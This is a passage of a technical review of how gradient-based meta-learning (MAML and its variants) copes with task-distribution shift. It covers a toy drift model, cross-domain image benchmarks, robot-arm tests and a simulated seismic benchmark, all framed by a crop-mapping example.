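In a one-parameter model, a shift can turn a good starting point into a bad one. Each task has the loss ½(θ − c)², where θ is the parameter and c is its best value for that task. In the old period, c has mean μ and variance 1 across tasks. The learner receives K = 4 samples, each equal to c plus noise of variance 4. Their mean is c + e, where the error e has variance 4/4 = 1.

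One gradient step on the samples moves θ a fraction α of the way to their mean:

θ' = θ − α(θ − c − e)

Subtracting c from both sides gives

θ' − c = (1 − α)(θ − c) + αe

The step removes part of the initial error and adds part of the sampling noise. Since e averages zero and is independent of c, squaring and averaging leaves no cross term:

expected loss = ½[(1 − α)²V + α²s²]

Here V is the average squared distance from the starting point to c, and s² = 1 is the variance of e. V is 1 when θ starts at μ. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best step size, V/(V + s²) = 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.25. Training from scratch means moving all the way to the sample mean (α = 1), which gives a loss of 0.5 wherever θ starts, twice the loss achieved with the archive.

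If the mean of c moves by 3 in the next period and everything else stays the same, V becomes 1 + 3² = 10. With the old starting point and step size, the expected loss is ½(0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 1) = 1.375. Training from scratch still gives 0.5.

| Procedure | Loss in the old period | Loss after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at μ, no adaptation | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Start at μ, one step of 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
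| Start at μ, three steps of 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Start at μ, one step of 10/11 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Training from scratch | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the shift, adaptation still cuts the loss from 5 to 1.375. A developer who compared only these two scores would think adaptation had worked well, even though ignoring the archive would have been better. With a step size of 0.5, ignoring the archive is better once the mean moves by more than √2, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation between old tasks. Training from scratch has also done better in a simulated seismic benchmark.

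More labels alone would not solve the problem, because one step of 0.5 covers only half the distance. Even with unlimited samples, the loss after the shift would be 1.25. A larger step would help. For V = 10, the formula gives a best step size of 10/11, with a loss of 5/11, or about 0.45. In a period without a shift, however, this larger step raises the loss from 0.25 to 0.42. If every period either stays the same or shifts by 3, the larger step gives a lower average loss only when shifts occur more than about 15% of the time.

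The example also has a Bayesian reading. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) shows that in linear models, stopping gradient descent early is equivalent to assuming a normal prior centred on the initialisation. A step of 0.5 corresponds to a prior with mean μ and variance 1, which was exactly right in the old period. After the shift, this prior has the wrong mean and is too narrow, and a step of 10/11 corresponds to increasing its variance to 10. MAML does not choose this variance for the developer. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) makes this criticism of an application to language learning, where MAML does not set the number of inner steps, even though that number restricts which solutions the model can reach.

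The bound of Fallah and colleagues would be a poor guide to the step size here. It grows with α, while the actual gap between the two periods falls from 1.125 at a step of 0.5 to 0.04 at 10/11. The larger step also exceeds their limit of 1/(2L), which is 0.5 in this example. (The example's loss has no upper limit, so strictly the bound doesn't apply to it.)

All tasks in the toy model have the same curvature, so MAML and ordinary pre-training produce the same starting point, and the example can't show how they differ. The model also has no features to learn. Most importantly, four samples are plenty to estimate its one parameter, which makes training from scratch look better than it would for a neural network with twenty labelled fields.

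Suppose instead that the model has 100 parameters, each behaving like the one above, and that the shift moves only some of them, each by 3. Training from scratch has a total loss of 50. The old starting point with the old step size has a loss of 25 if nothing moves, and each shifted parameter adds 1.125, so it beats training from scratch as long as no more than 22 parameters shift. *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization* (2019) gives a related condition for a fixed population of tasks: a shared centre learned from earlier tasks helps most when each task has few examples and the tasks' solutions lie much closer to that centre than to zero.

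### Giving more weight to similar old tasks

If a developer knows something about the new population, one option is to change which old tasks count most. Fallah and colleagues point out that their bound becomes smaller if meta-training gives more weight to tasks close to the new one. Sun, Tanaka and Iwata (2024), in *Meta-Learning under Task Shift*, turn this idea into a method. They multiply the query loss of each training task T by

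w(T) = p_test(T) / p_train(T)

A task twice as common in the new population as in the training population gets a weight of 2. Averaging the weighted losses over the training population cancels p_train and gives the expected loss on the new population.

The method requires unlabelled data from several tasks in the new population during meta-training. Sun and colleagues used 30 such tasks. They use a neural network to turn each task's inputs into features, compare these features to measure how similar two tasks are, and estimate both densities from the similarities. The agency could apply the method in May by downloading the new season's images, but not before the season starts.

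The method also assumes that a task's inputs show what kind of task it is. That may hold for a district with unusual terrain or field sizes, but it fails under pure concept shift, which cannot be detected from unlabelled images.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar object classes rather than new time periods. For MiniImagenet, they split the classes into two clusters by visual similarity. They drew the training classes from one whole cluster and a tenth of the other, and tested on unused classes from that second cluster. Weighting raised accuracy from 36.5% to 43.6% on 5-way 3-shot tasks. On 20-way 1-shot tasks with Omniglot characters, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 92.9%. These figures are for prototypical networks, a metric-based method, so they are only indirect evidence about MAML. The unweighted model also had no access to the unlabelled tasks. An earlier weighting method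 with access to them reached 37.8% on the MiniImagenet tasks.

As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, the two populations must overlap, because the weights become unusable when p_train is close to zero. To estimate how many equally weighted tasks a weighted sample is worth, a standard method divides the number of tasks by the average squared weight. In the drift example, a shift of 1 gives an average squared weight of e, so 500 tasks are worth about 184. With a shift of 3, almost no old task looks like the new ones, and reweighting can't create any that do. The average squared weight is then e⁹, or about 8,100, and the 500 tasks are worth less than one.

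### Adapting the starting point itself

Devos and Dandi (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn*, adapt the initialisation instead. They group tasks into families, each with its own task distribution. When a new family appears, the developer first takes a meta-learning step on a few of its tasks, which moves the initialisation from θ to a value suited to that family. The usual inner loop then adapts this value to the task of interest. Meta-training runs both stages on many families and chooses θ to minimise the loss after the second stage.

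For the agency, a family could be a year. It would label a few districts in the new season, use them to correct the initialisation, and then adapt to every other district with twenty fields each. In the drift example, the learner could move the starting point to the average of the sample means from L new tasks. The expected squared error of this average as an estimate of the new mean of c is 2/L, so the expected loss on the next task, with a step of 0.5, is 0.25 + 0.25/L. With five tasks it is 0.30, down from 1.375. This is close to the loss before the shift, and the correction doesn't require knowing the size of the shift in advance.

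The method needs labels from several new tasks and, for meta-training, many past families. Devos and Dandi had mixed results, which they attribute mainly to having too few families. On tieredImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they trained on 20 object categories and tested on 8 others. Adapting the initialisation on two tasks from the new category raised their method's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks from 60.8% to 63.9%. The same step raised MAML's accuracy from 62.1% to 62.6%. The margins of error were three to four points, so the final difference between the two methods is not meaningful. On Omniglot, with whole alphabets held out, their method remained slightly behind MAML.

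The method did better when the researchers could generate as many families as they liked. When a simulated running robot faced a new pattern of changing gravity, the method scored −62.8 after both stages, against −70.0 for MAML (higher is better). In regression on sequences of sine waves, it adapted to new frequencies much better than a version of MAML for such sequences. An agency with five years of data has only five families, one per year, and even 20 seemed too few for photographs.

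### Preparing for shifts of several sizes

Ajay and colleagues assume that during training the developer has no data from the new task population and does not know how far it will be from the original. Their method, distributionally adaptive meta-reinforcement learning, prepares several policies. It trains each policy on the hardest task population it can find within a set distance of the original. That distance is zero for one policy and progressively larger for the others.

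Policies prepared for large shifts adapt more slowly, for much the same reason that the step of 10/11 does worse in a normal period. Ajay and colleagues show this mismatch in a simplified problem of searching for a hidden goal. When the actual shift differs from the one prepared for, the extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the larger shift divided by the smaller. Having several policies limits this mismatch.

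After deployment, the system tries the policies on tasks from the new population and gradually favours those that earn more reward. In the experiments, it had 250 trials, each with several attempts at a task. On four simulated problems of navigation and moving objects, it matched or beat three other methods fine-tuned with the same number of trials, and its lead grew as the shift grew. The training and test tasks differed in the location of the target or, in one problem, the wind speed. The policies adapt through a recurrent network's memory rather than by gradient steps, so the results do not directly test MAML. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) also uses deliberately difficult task populations for training and reports better results when the mix of task types changes.

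This approach still requires some knowledge of what could change. Ajay and colleagues generate task populations unlike those in training with a model learned from the training tasks, so the policies are not trained for kinds of change that this model cannot represent. The new task population must also stay the same during the trials. A crop-mapping agency cannot run 250 trials in a season, but it could apply the idea on a small scale by meta-training with several inner step sizes and choosing between them on a few labelled districts from the new year.

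## Benchmark tests with tasks from unfamiliar datasets

The original image tests of MAML drew training and test tasks from the same dataset. In 2019 and 2020, three research groups took test tasks from other datasets and compared MAML with ordinary pre-training. Their networks are small by today's standards, so the accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons still matter because they helped shift research on unfamiliar types of image from meta-learning towards fine-tuning.

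### From everyday objects to birds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, first checked whether earlier comparisons had treated pre-training fairly. For their baseline, they trained a network to classify all the training classes at once, froze its feature extractor, and trained a new final layer on each support set with 100 gradient updates. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from MiniImageNet, the baseline scored 62.5%, about the same as MAML's 62.7% with the same small network. Earlier work had reported about 50% for pre-training. Most of the improvement came from data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the training images), without which the baseline scored 54.5%.

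Chen and colleagues then switched to a deeper, 18-layer network and varied the training images, using MiniImageNet's everyday objects and CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. MiniImageNet's 64 training classes include only three kinds of bird, none of which appear in CUB, according to *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification* (2019). Chen and colleagues used FOMAML to save memory. The accuracies below are for 5-way 5-shot tasks.

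| Training images | Test images | Pre-training with a new final layer | FOMAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Other birds | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| Everyday objects | Other everyday objects | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| Everyday objects | Birds | 65.6% | 51.3% |

The first and last rows use the same 50 test species, so only the training images differ. Training on everyday objects instead of birds lowered the score for pre-training by 17 points and for FOMAML by 32.

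Chen and colleagues attribute FOMAML's larger loss to too little adaptation, since it took only a few inner steps while the baseline took 100. When they gave FOMAML 100 steps as well, its accuracy rose significantly, particularly in the test that went from everyday objects to birds. In the toy model of drift, a single step was also too few after the shift. But more adaptation could reduce the accuracy of prototypical networks, the metric-based method, when the test images were close to the training images.

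A test on handwriting had the opposite result. The training tasks used Omniglot characters without the Latin alphabet, and the test tasks used digits and English letters from another collection, EMNIST. With one example per class, FOMAML scored 72.0% and the baseline 63.9%. With five, the scores were 88.2% and 86.0%. Chen and colleagues did not augment the data here, partly because rotating a character can turn it into a different one. They think the baseline overfitted the training characters. FOMAML therefore does not always do worse than the baseline on an unfamiliar collection, and the result depends partly on how well the developer can train the baseline.

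### Ten image collections in one benchmark

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten image collections, including photographs, sketches, textures, mushrooms and road signs. Its tasks are less uniform than the usual 5-way ones. Most have between 5 and 50 classes, and the support set can contain up to 500 images, divided unevenly among the classes. This is closer to the agency's situation, since one district may have six crops and the next fifteen.

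A varying number of classes is a problem for standard MAML, which learns starting values for a final layer of fixed size. Triantafillou and colleagues set the final layer of FOMAML to zero at the start of every task. They also designed a hybrid, Proto-MAML, which gives the final layer a better start. For each class k, it averages the features of the support images to get a prototype c_k. The squared distance from an image's features g to the prototype is

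‖g − c_k‖² = ‖g‖² − 2c_k·g + ‖c_k‖²

Since ‖g‖² is the same for every class, choosing the nearest prototype means choosing the class that maximizes 2c_k·g − ‖c_k‖². This expression is a linear layer with weights 2c_k and biases −‖c_k‖². Proto-MAML starts from these weights and biases, then takes the usual gradient steps.

In the first experiment, all training images came from ImageNet, the photograph collection that contains MiniImageNet, so the other nine collections were unfamiliar. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network beat FOMAML on six of the nine and averaged 58.2% across them, against 54.2% for FOMAML. The largest gap was on road signs, where fine-tuning scored 66.8% and FOMAML 50.9%. FOMAML did better on birds, with 63.6% against 57.3%. Proto-MAML averaged 58.4%, so giving the final layer better initial weights was enough to match fine-tuning.

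The researchers then trained on classes from eight of the collections and held out two entirely, one of road signs and one, MSCOCO, of everyday objects in photographs. FOMAML's accuracy rose greatly on new classes from some of the collections now included in training, for example from 56.2% to 76.4% on aircraft. But it fell from 50.9% to 42.9% on road signs and from 35.3% to 29.4% on MSCOCO, while the accuracy of fine-tuning barely changed on either. This fits the bound of Fallah and colleagues, under which extra training tasks help only if they bring the archive closer to the new task. The new mix may have moved the archive further from MSCOCO, because training drew on each collection equally often and so used fewer ImageNet photographs.

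FOMAML's results also depended heavily on the inner step size. With a step of 0.01, it averaged 39.6% on the nine unfamiliar collections. Raising the step to about 0.1 added 14.5 points there and 9.4 points on new ImageNet classes. The smaller step was evidently too small everywhere, but it hurt accuracy more on unfamiliar data, as the drift example would suggest. The 14.5-point gain is more than three times FOMAML's remaining deficit to fine-tuning, so some reports that MAML fails under domain change may reflect poor tuning.

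To isolate the effect of meta-training, Triantafillou and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way and then applied Proto-MAML's adaptation procedure to them at test time. Meta-trained networks usually did slightly better than these networks when all training data came from ImageNet. When the training data came from eight datasets, the advantage often disappeared, and meta-training sometimes reduced accuracy.

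### From photographs to satellite images and X-rays

Bird photographs still have a lot in common with everyday photographs. In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) trained models on MiniImageNet and tested them on four datasets that are progressively less like it: photographs of diseased crops, satellite images of land use, close-ups of skin lesions, and chest X-rays. The satellite images lack perspective, the skin close-ups also lack natural scenes, and the X-rays lack colour as well.

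All methods used the same 10-layer network and 5-way tasks with 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class. These are the accuracies with five, where guessing gives 20%:

| Test images | MAML | Pre-trained, body frozen | Pre-trained, all layers fine-tuned | Random body, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 78.1% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 69.7% |
| Satellite images | 71.7% | 75.7% | 79.1% | 58.0% |
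| Skin lesions | 40.1% | 43.6% | 48.1% | 37.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 23.5% | 25.4% | 26.0% | 21.8% |

MAML averaged 58.1% across the 5-shot and 20-shot tests, and full fine-tuning averaged 64.5%. Guo and colleagues report a lower average for MAML, 38.75%, which includes zeros for the four 50-shot tests because MAML ran out of memory on them.

MAML's deficit was largest for crop diseases, the collection most like the training images, and smallest for X-rays, where every method was close to guessing. It therefore did not grow steadily with distance from the training images. Guo and colleagues suggest that meta-learning fits the training tasks so closely that it becomes worse on tasks from another population, but their comparison can't distinguish this from the effect of poor settings. They leave open how a developer should choose the settings when the only tuning data come from the old domain.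 The agency would face the same problem before a new season.

Later work on these collections had mixed results. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) used another kind of network and found that meta-training it for fine-tuning helped slightly on the collections closer to MiniImageNet, while simple fine-tuning was better on the more distant ones. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) altered the features artificially during meta-training and found that meta-learning consistently beat pre-training when both the meta-learned and pre-trained models were fine-tuned for 50 passes over the support data. By then, according to *ReFine* (2022), new methods for the problem mostly built on pre-training and fine-tuning. Researchers still use the four collections as a benchmark, for example in *Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning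 with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026).

### What MAML changes when it adapts

The work by Raghu and colleagues that led to ANIL, the variant that adapts only the final layer, may explain these losses. They considered two possible reasons why MAML works. Its initialisation might let the whole network change rapidly for each task, or it might already contain features that suit new tasks with little change.

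In their first experiment, they used standard MAML to train a network with four body layers and a final layer, then froze some of the layers during adaptation to test tasks. On 5-way 5-shot MiniImageNet tasks, accuracy was 63.1% when every layer could adapt and 61.0% when only the final layer could. With one example per class, the figures were 46.9% and 46.3%.

The second experiment compared each layer's output before and after adaptation. Raghu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of neurons in two layers whose activity rises and falls together across many images. The similarity score runs from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for equivalent ones. It was above 0.9 for the body's layers and below 0.5 for the final layer. Adaptation already changed the body this little a third of the way through meta-training.

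Raghu and colleagues also compared the features of ANIL and MAML. The average similarity between an ANIL network and a MAML network was 0.50, almost the same as the 0.51 between two MAML networks that started from different random parameters. Letting the body adapt during meta-training therefore made little difference to the features it learned. After ANIL training, they could discard the final layer and classify each test image by how similar its features were to those of the support images. This method scored 62.2% on the 5-shot tasks without any gradient steps.

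The outer loop still seemed to produce better features than ordinary training. With the same similarity rule, MAML features scored 61.5%, features from ordinary classification training 54.4%, and random features 43.2%. The 54.4% is close to the 54.5% that Chen and colleagues got from pre-training without data augmentation. Augmentation raised their baseline to MAML's level, so part of the advantage Raghu and colleagues found may come from how they trained the ordinary classifier.

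### Do reused features fail in a new domain?

Together, these findings suggest but do not establish that MAML fails when the domain changes because it relies on features it has already learned, such as features of everyday objects that do not suit X-rays. Raghu and colleagues tested only on new classes from familiar collections, so their experiments don't show whether the body would stay almost fixed on unfamiliar images, or how much accuracy would be lost if it did.

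Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence, although for pre-trained networks rather than MAML. Across the four unfamiliar collections and three numbers of examples, a frozen body averaged 64.2% and full fine-tuning 67.2%, so reusing old features lowered the average by three points. The frozen body also beat MAML in all eight tests that MAML completed, so reusing features can't by itself explain MAML's deficit. Worse features or too little adaptation are more likely causes.

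Freezing the body lowered accuracy on skin lesions by 4.6 points with five examples per class and by 9.1 points with fifty, because the larger support set could train better features. On X-rays with fifty examples, the frozen body was slightly more accurate. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the first layer changed most in relative terms on every collection. Fine-tuning only the last layer of the pre-trained network, along with the new classifier, averaged 67.4%, so the changes to the first layer did not improve accuracy, even though their size seems to suggest that a new domain requires new low-level features.

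Babu (2025), in *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures*, found that adapting only the later layers significantly reduced accuracy in a network that receives a stream of images, predicts the class of each one, and gets the correct label one step later. Each layer has its own memory, which lets it adjust to the task as labels arrive. The test classes came from the same collections as the training classes, Omniglot and a set of small photographs called CIFAR-FS, so the early layers needed to adapt even without a change of domain. This is only indirect evidence about MAML, because the network adapts through its memory rather than by gradient steps.

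Whether reused features are good enough therefore depends on the network and the number of labels as well as the distance between domains. Babu also reports that hypernetworks, which generate the parameters of another network, learned more generalisable starting points than standard networks when trained with MAML. This too suggests that some of the failures come from the network's design. With twenty labelled fields, the agency has little reason to rule out adapting only the final layer just because a district is new.

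### A reply based on task diversity

In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) challenged the growing belief that pre-training always outperforms meta-learning. They compared pre-training with MAML on 21 benchmarks, with the same network and optimiser, and trained both models until they stopped improving. For pre-training, they froze the body of the network and fitted a new final layer to each support set.

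They measured each difference with Cohen's d:

d = (mean accuracy of pre-training − mean accuracy of MAML) / standard deviation across tasks

A positive value favours pre-training, and 0.2 is small by convention. The measure is useful here because, with 300 to 500 test tasks per comparison, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant.

Miranda and colleagues expected the result to depend on how varied a benchmark's tasks are. To measure this variety, they ran each task's data through a fixed network and recorded how sensitive the network's predictions were to each parameter. They defined a benchmark's diversity as the average distance between the sensitivities for two of its tasks. Most benchmarks in the high-diversity group combine four or more image collections.

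On average, pre-training was more accurate in the low-diversity group (d = 0.09), and MAML was more accurate in the high-diversity group (d = −0.105). In most of the experiments, a d of about 0.06 corresponded to one percentage point of accuracy, so both differences are between one and two points.

The average for low diversity is small, but individual differences were large in both directions. Of 40 comparisons, pre-training won 20 and MAML 19, and one was too close to call. The values ranged from 1.33 in favour of pre-training on textures to 1.04 in favour of MAML on birds. On MiniImageNet, pre-training beat full MAML with five inner steps at test time but lost to it with ten. In the high-diversity group, more than half of the comparisons showed no meaningful difference. Diversity was therefore a poor predictor of which method would win on a particular collection.

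The results refute the claim that pre-training is always better, but they have little bearing on Chen and Guo's findings. Miranda and colleagues measured how much tasks differ within a benchmark, while Chen and Guo varied the distance between the training and test data. An archive of a hundred very different districts would count as highly diverse, but next year's data could still be unlike any of it.

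### New skills for a robot arm

*Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (Atamuradov, 2025) changed the skill that a simulated robot arm had to learn, whereas the image tests change what a classifier sees. The eight training tasks included opening a door, closing a drawer and sweeping, and the five test tasks included closing a door and pulling a lever. The arm and the simulator stayed the same. In each round of meta-training, the model attempted a task ten times and then took one inner step on it.

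After 300 rounds, the model succeeded in 21.0% of attempts on the training tasks and 13.2% on the test tasks. The gap may be larger, because the success rates given for the eight individual training tasks average 25.4%. Most of the success on test tasks came from closing doors (42% of attempts) and sweeping objects into place (20%), which both resemble training tasks. The arm opened drawers in 4% of attempts and never pulled the lever or placed an object on a shelf.

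Early in meta-training, the success rate was higher on the test tasks than on the training tasks. The training rate then kept rising while the test rate levelled off and declined slightly. One would expect this if meta-training gradually specialises the initialisation for the training population, as Guo and colleagues suggested for images. Developers could hold out some unusual tasks and use them to decide when to stop meta-training.

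Atamuradov also measured the average reward on four test tasks after one, two and three gradient steps:

- When opening a drawer or placing an object on a shelf, the first step helped, but later steps added little or made the result worse.
- Closing a door improved more slowly and continued to improve with each step.
- Pulling the lever was barely better than with an untrained model after any number of steps.

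Atamuradov attributes the declines to meta-training with a single inner step. In Finn and colleagues' sine-wave test, a model also meta-trained with one inner step kept improving with more steps, but its test tasks came from the training distribution. On unfamiliar tasks, a developer can't assume that either stopping after one step or continuing is safe. Atamuradov compared MAML only with an untrained model, so the experiment can't show whether MAML was worth using. Ordinary pre-training on the same eight tasks might have done just as well.

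### Why a new dataset is not a new year

These experiments all change the source or content of the tasks, but none separates training and test data by date. Some of the test photographs may well be older than the training photographs. The robot simulator has no dates, and Babu's images arrive in an order the researcher chose.

The cross-dataset image tests also replace the classes. A model trained on dogs and chairs has to recognise sparrows, so its old final layer is useless and its accuracy would be no better than chance without the support set. The agency still has to recognise wheat and barley in a new year. Last year's classifier may be right about most fields, and the support set has to correct its errors without introducing many new ones. A method that learns new classes well may not make such corrections well. The benchmarks also cannot contain concept shift between the old classes,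 because those classes never appear in the test tasks.

One also cannot treat a new year as a milder version of a new dataset. Satellite images look very different from everyday photographs, but a pre-trained network with a new final layer still classified 76% of them correctly in 5-way tasks, because the land-use classes remained easy to tell apart. Data from a warm April may look far more like the training data and still cause more errors.

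The image benchmarks draw the support and query sets at random from the same images, so the labeled examples used for adaptation are representative of those the model has to classify. An agency that labels fields in May for a map in June has no such guarantee, because the crops keep growing after the fields are labeled.

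## A simulated seismic benchmark with measured shift

In the image tests, unfamiliar data also meant unfamiliar classes, and researchers could only judge by eye how much the test images differed from the training images. Myren and colleagues avoid both problems with earthquake data. In every task, the model decides whether a five-second recording contains an earthquake or only background noise, and a simulator controls how the earthquakes differ between tasks. Keeping the classes fixed makes this closer to the agency's problem, because wheat has the same label in a new district.

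### How the tasks differ

The benchmark, SeisTask, has 243 tasks of 420 recordings each, half with an earthquake and half without. The earthquakes come from a simulation of waves travelling through a slice of ground about three kilometres wide. Myren and colleagues vary five settings over three levels and use every combination once (3⁵ = 243):

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
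| Circular bodies in the ground | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Horizontal layer partitions | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wave speed (km/s) | 1.5–3.75 | 3.75–6 | either range |
| Source frequency (Hz) | 1–8 | 8–15 | either range |
| Shape of the initial pulse | Ricker | Spike | Gabor |

The levels stay fixed within a task, but each simulated earthquake has its own random source and sensor positions, and its own random ground structure and wave speeds within those levels. Myren and colleagues then add real noise recorded in Italy, with five times the power of the earthquake signal. The earthquake begins at a random moment, so a model can't succeed by always using the same part of the recording.

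Only p(x | earthquake) differs between tasks, because earthquakes make up half of every task and the noise has the same distribution throughout. For example, a faint pulse that a model could safely classify as noise in one task may be an earthquake in another. This change counts as concept shift in the taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues because the class shares stay fixed.

A second test set, OOD-STEAD, contains real earthquakes from the Stanford Earthquake Dataset. Myren and colleagues sorted these recordings by how strongly the earthquake stands out from the noise and divided them into 35 groups. To make a task from each group, they drew 300 earthquakes and paired them with 300 noise recordings. Several things change at once in this test set, because the earthquakes are real, the noise comes from another collection, and the signal strength varies from task to task.

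### How to measure the shift

Few benchmarks allow a direct measurement of shift. Li, Bohdal and colleagues (2021) present one in *A Channel Coding Benchmark for Meta-Learning*, in which a model has to recover a message from a noisy radio signal. They controlled the noise, so they could generate as many signals as they needed and estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test signals. Myren and colleagues instead measured the shift through its effect on trained networks.

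They trained ten copies of their largest network on each task alone, then tested every task's models on all the other tasks. For each task, they calculated the share of the 242 other tasks' models that did worse on it than its own model. (The paper's main text reverses this definition, but the formula and the interpretation of the results fit the version given here.) If all tasks were interchangeable, the shares would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but most were near 1. A task's own model usually did best, though models from other tasks sometimes beat it.

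This measure counts wins but not their size. If every task's own model scored 80% and every other model scored 79%, the share would be 1 for all tasks, even though the models transferred with almost no loss.

The second measure compares what two networks compute. Myren and colleagues pass the recordings from both tasks through both tasks' models and collect the features that each network produces just before its classification layers. Let X and Y be the two tables of features, with one row per recording and each column shifted to average zero. Their similarity is the linear *centred kernel alignment*:

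s(X, Y) = 100 · ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when features of one network rise and fall together with features of the other. The score is 0 when they are unrelated and 100 when the two sets of features are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. (The paper prints squares on both terms of the denominator, which looks like a misprint, because a network compared with itself would then not score 100.)

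Myren and colleagues grouped pairs of tasks by similarity score to check that this similarity matters for accuracy. A model trained on one task in a pair did better on the other when the two were more similar, and the relationship was roughly linear. The agency could not use this measure to decide whether twenty labels are enough for a new district, because it requires a model already trained on that district.

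### How clustering set the test tasks apart

Myren and colleagues split the 243 tasks by clustering, because a random split would have drawn the training and test tasks from the same population. Their algorithm starts with each task as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, until all the tasks form one tree. They used one of the tree's two main branches, with 102 tasks, as the test set and kept the other 141 tasks for training and validation.

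Accuracy dropped markedly when models trained on tasks from the second branch classified recordings from the first, so the split creates a task-distribution shift. But the branches are based on the networks' features and may not correspond to any single simulator setting, so the results do not show whether, for example, a new pulse shape is harder to adapt to than a new wave speed. A researcher could test this with the same simulator by holding out one level of one setting at a time.

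### Four methods and four network sizes

Myren and colleagues compared Reptile, FOMAML, ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning, and training from scratch. Their convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the recording, had 389, 3,921, 24,593 or 274,017 parameters.

They also varied the amount of data. The archive contained 2N labelled examples per class from each of the 141 old tasks, with N between 5 and 50, for a total of 2,820 to 28,200 recordings. For adaptation, the models received K = 1, 5, 10 or 50 examples per class from the new task. With two classes, K = 10 means twenty labels, the same number as the agency's fields.

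The first three methods trained on nearly equal amounts of data, and their adapted models received identical support sets. Myren and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each combination of method, network size and N. Fine-tuning could change every layer of the pre-trained network, which makes it a stronger competitor than the frozen networks used in some of the image tests.

### Where meta-learning helped

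Myren and colleagues measured accuracy after each of up to 20 rounds of adaptation. They report the results in plots, not tables, and draw conclusions about which method did better under which conditions. In the first five rounds, the meta-learned models usually did as well as the pre-trained ones or better. They were also less likely to lose accuracy by overfitting the support set.

With at least five examples per class, a round consists of five gradient steps for Reptile and ordinary pre-training but one for FOMAML. Reptile therefore gained its early lead over pre-training with the same number of steps, while FOMAML gained its lead with a fifth as many. The difference also makes it hard to rank the two meta-learning methods. Reptile did as well as FOMAML or better in most conditions, and Myren and colleagues suggest that its extra steps may be the reason. But the order often changed. On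 the simulated test tasks, Reptile was ahead with one example per class and behind with five.

Myren and colleagues measured overall performance by the best accuracy each method reached in any round. On the real recordings, meta-learning matched or beat ordinary pre-training in almost every condition, most clearly when the archive or the support set was small. On the simulated test tasks, it usually did at least as well as pre-training, except when both the network and the archive were large. The differences between the methods shrank as the networks and support sets grew.

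This result seems to contradict the image tests, where FOMAML lost more accuracy than pre-training when the domain changed. Differences in procedure could explain this. Chen and colleagues blamed the loss on too few inner steps, whereas every method here had up to 20 rounds. The seismic networks are also much smaller, and their output classes never change. A network with a few thousand parameters has little room for features that suit every task, so it may depend more on changing its features for each one. Myren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

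### Choosing the best step afterwards

In the best-round comparison, Myren and colleagues used the evaluation data to identify the best round. The agency could not do this without labelling more fields, because using all twenty of its fields for adaptation would leave none for deciding when to stop.

This choice probably favours ordinary pre-training more than meta-learning. For instance, with the 24,593-parameter network and one example per class, the pre-trained model eventually reached a better solution on the simulated tasks but then got worse with further training, and its best score leaves out that decline. The meta-learned models might have compared more favourably if the stopping point had been fixed in advance, because they reached good solutions within a few rounds and changed less afterwards.

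Myren and colleagues tried several step sizes for each method, network size and amount of archive data, then used one outer step size, 0.0005, and one inner step size, 0.01, for all the final models. This kept any method from winning through more careful tuning, but the shared setting may not suit all of them equally. They also chose it on validation tasks from the old population. In the Meta-Dataset experiments, raising FOMAML's inner step from 0.01 to about 0.1 helped most on unfamiliar collections. A larger inner step might also have helped here, because on the real recordings the models improved quickly at first and then slowly approached their best accuracy. A step too small for the shift would explain this pattern, but so could a poor match between the old features and the new data.

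### When training from scratch won

On the simulated test tasks, both meta-learning and ordinary pre-training usually beat training from scratch. On the real recordings, they did so only when N was at most 10 and the support set had at least five examples per class. With a large archive, training from scratch was better.

Myren and colleagues conclude that a large archive produces "dug-in" models, which adapt efficiently to data like the archive but need more labels to learn something very different. The drift example followed this pattern.

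But their baseline does not establish this, because N sets both the amount of old-task data for the adapted models and the number of new-task labels for the models trained from scratch. The paper gives the number of labels as 3N per class, so at N = 50 the from-scratch models would have 150 labelled examples per class, while the adapted models have at most 50 and sometimes only one. (The appendix sets aside only N real recordings per class for adaptation, so the from-scratch models may have had fewer than 3N.) Either way, only the baseline gets more new-task labels as N grows, so it could overtake the adapted models even if a larger archive did them no harm.

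The agency would want to know how the two approaches compare when both receive the same twenty labels, but the experiment was not designed to test this. When labels are few, the design may understate the value of adaptation. If the baseline did have 3N labels per class, it had 15 at N = 5, and models adapted on only five per class still beat it.

### Similar tasks mattered more than diverse ones

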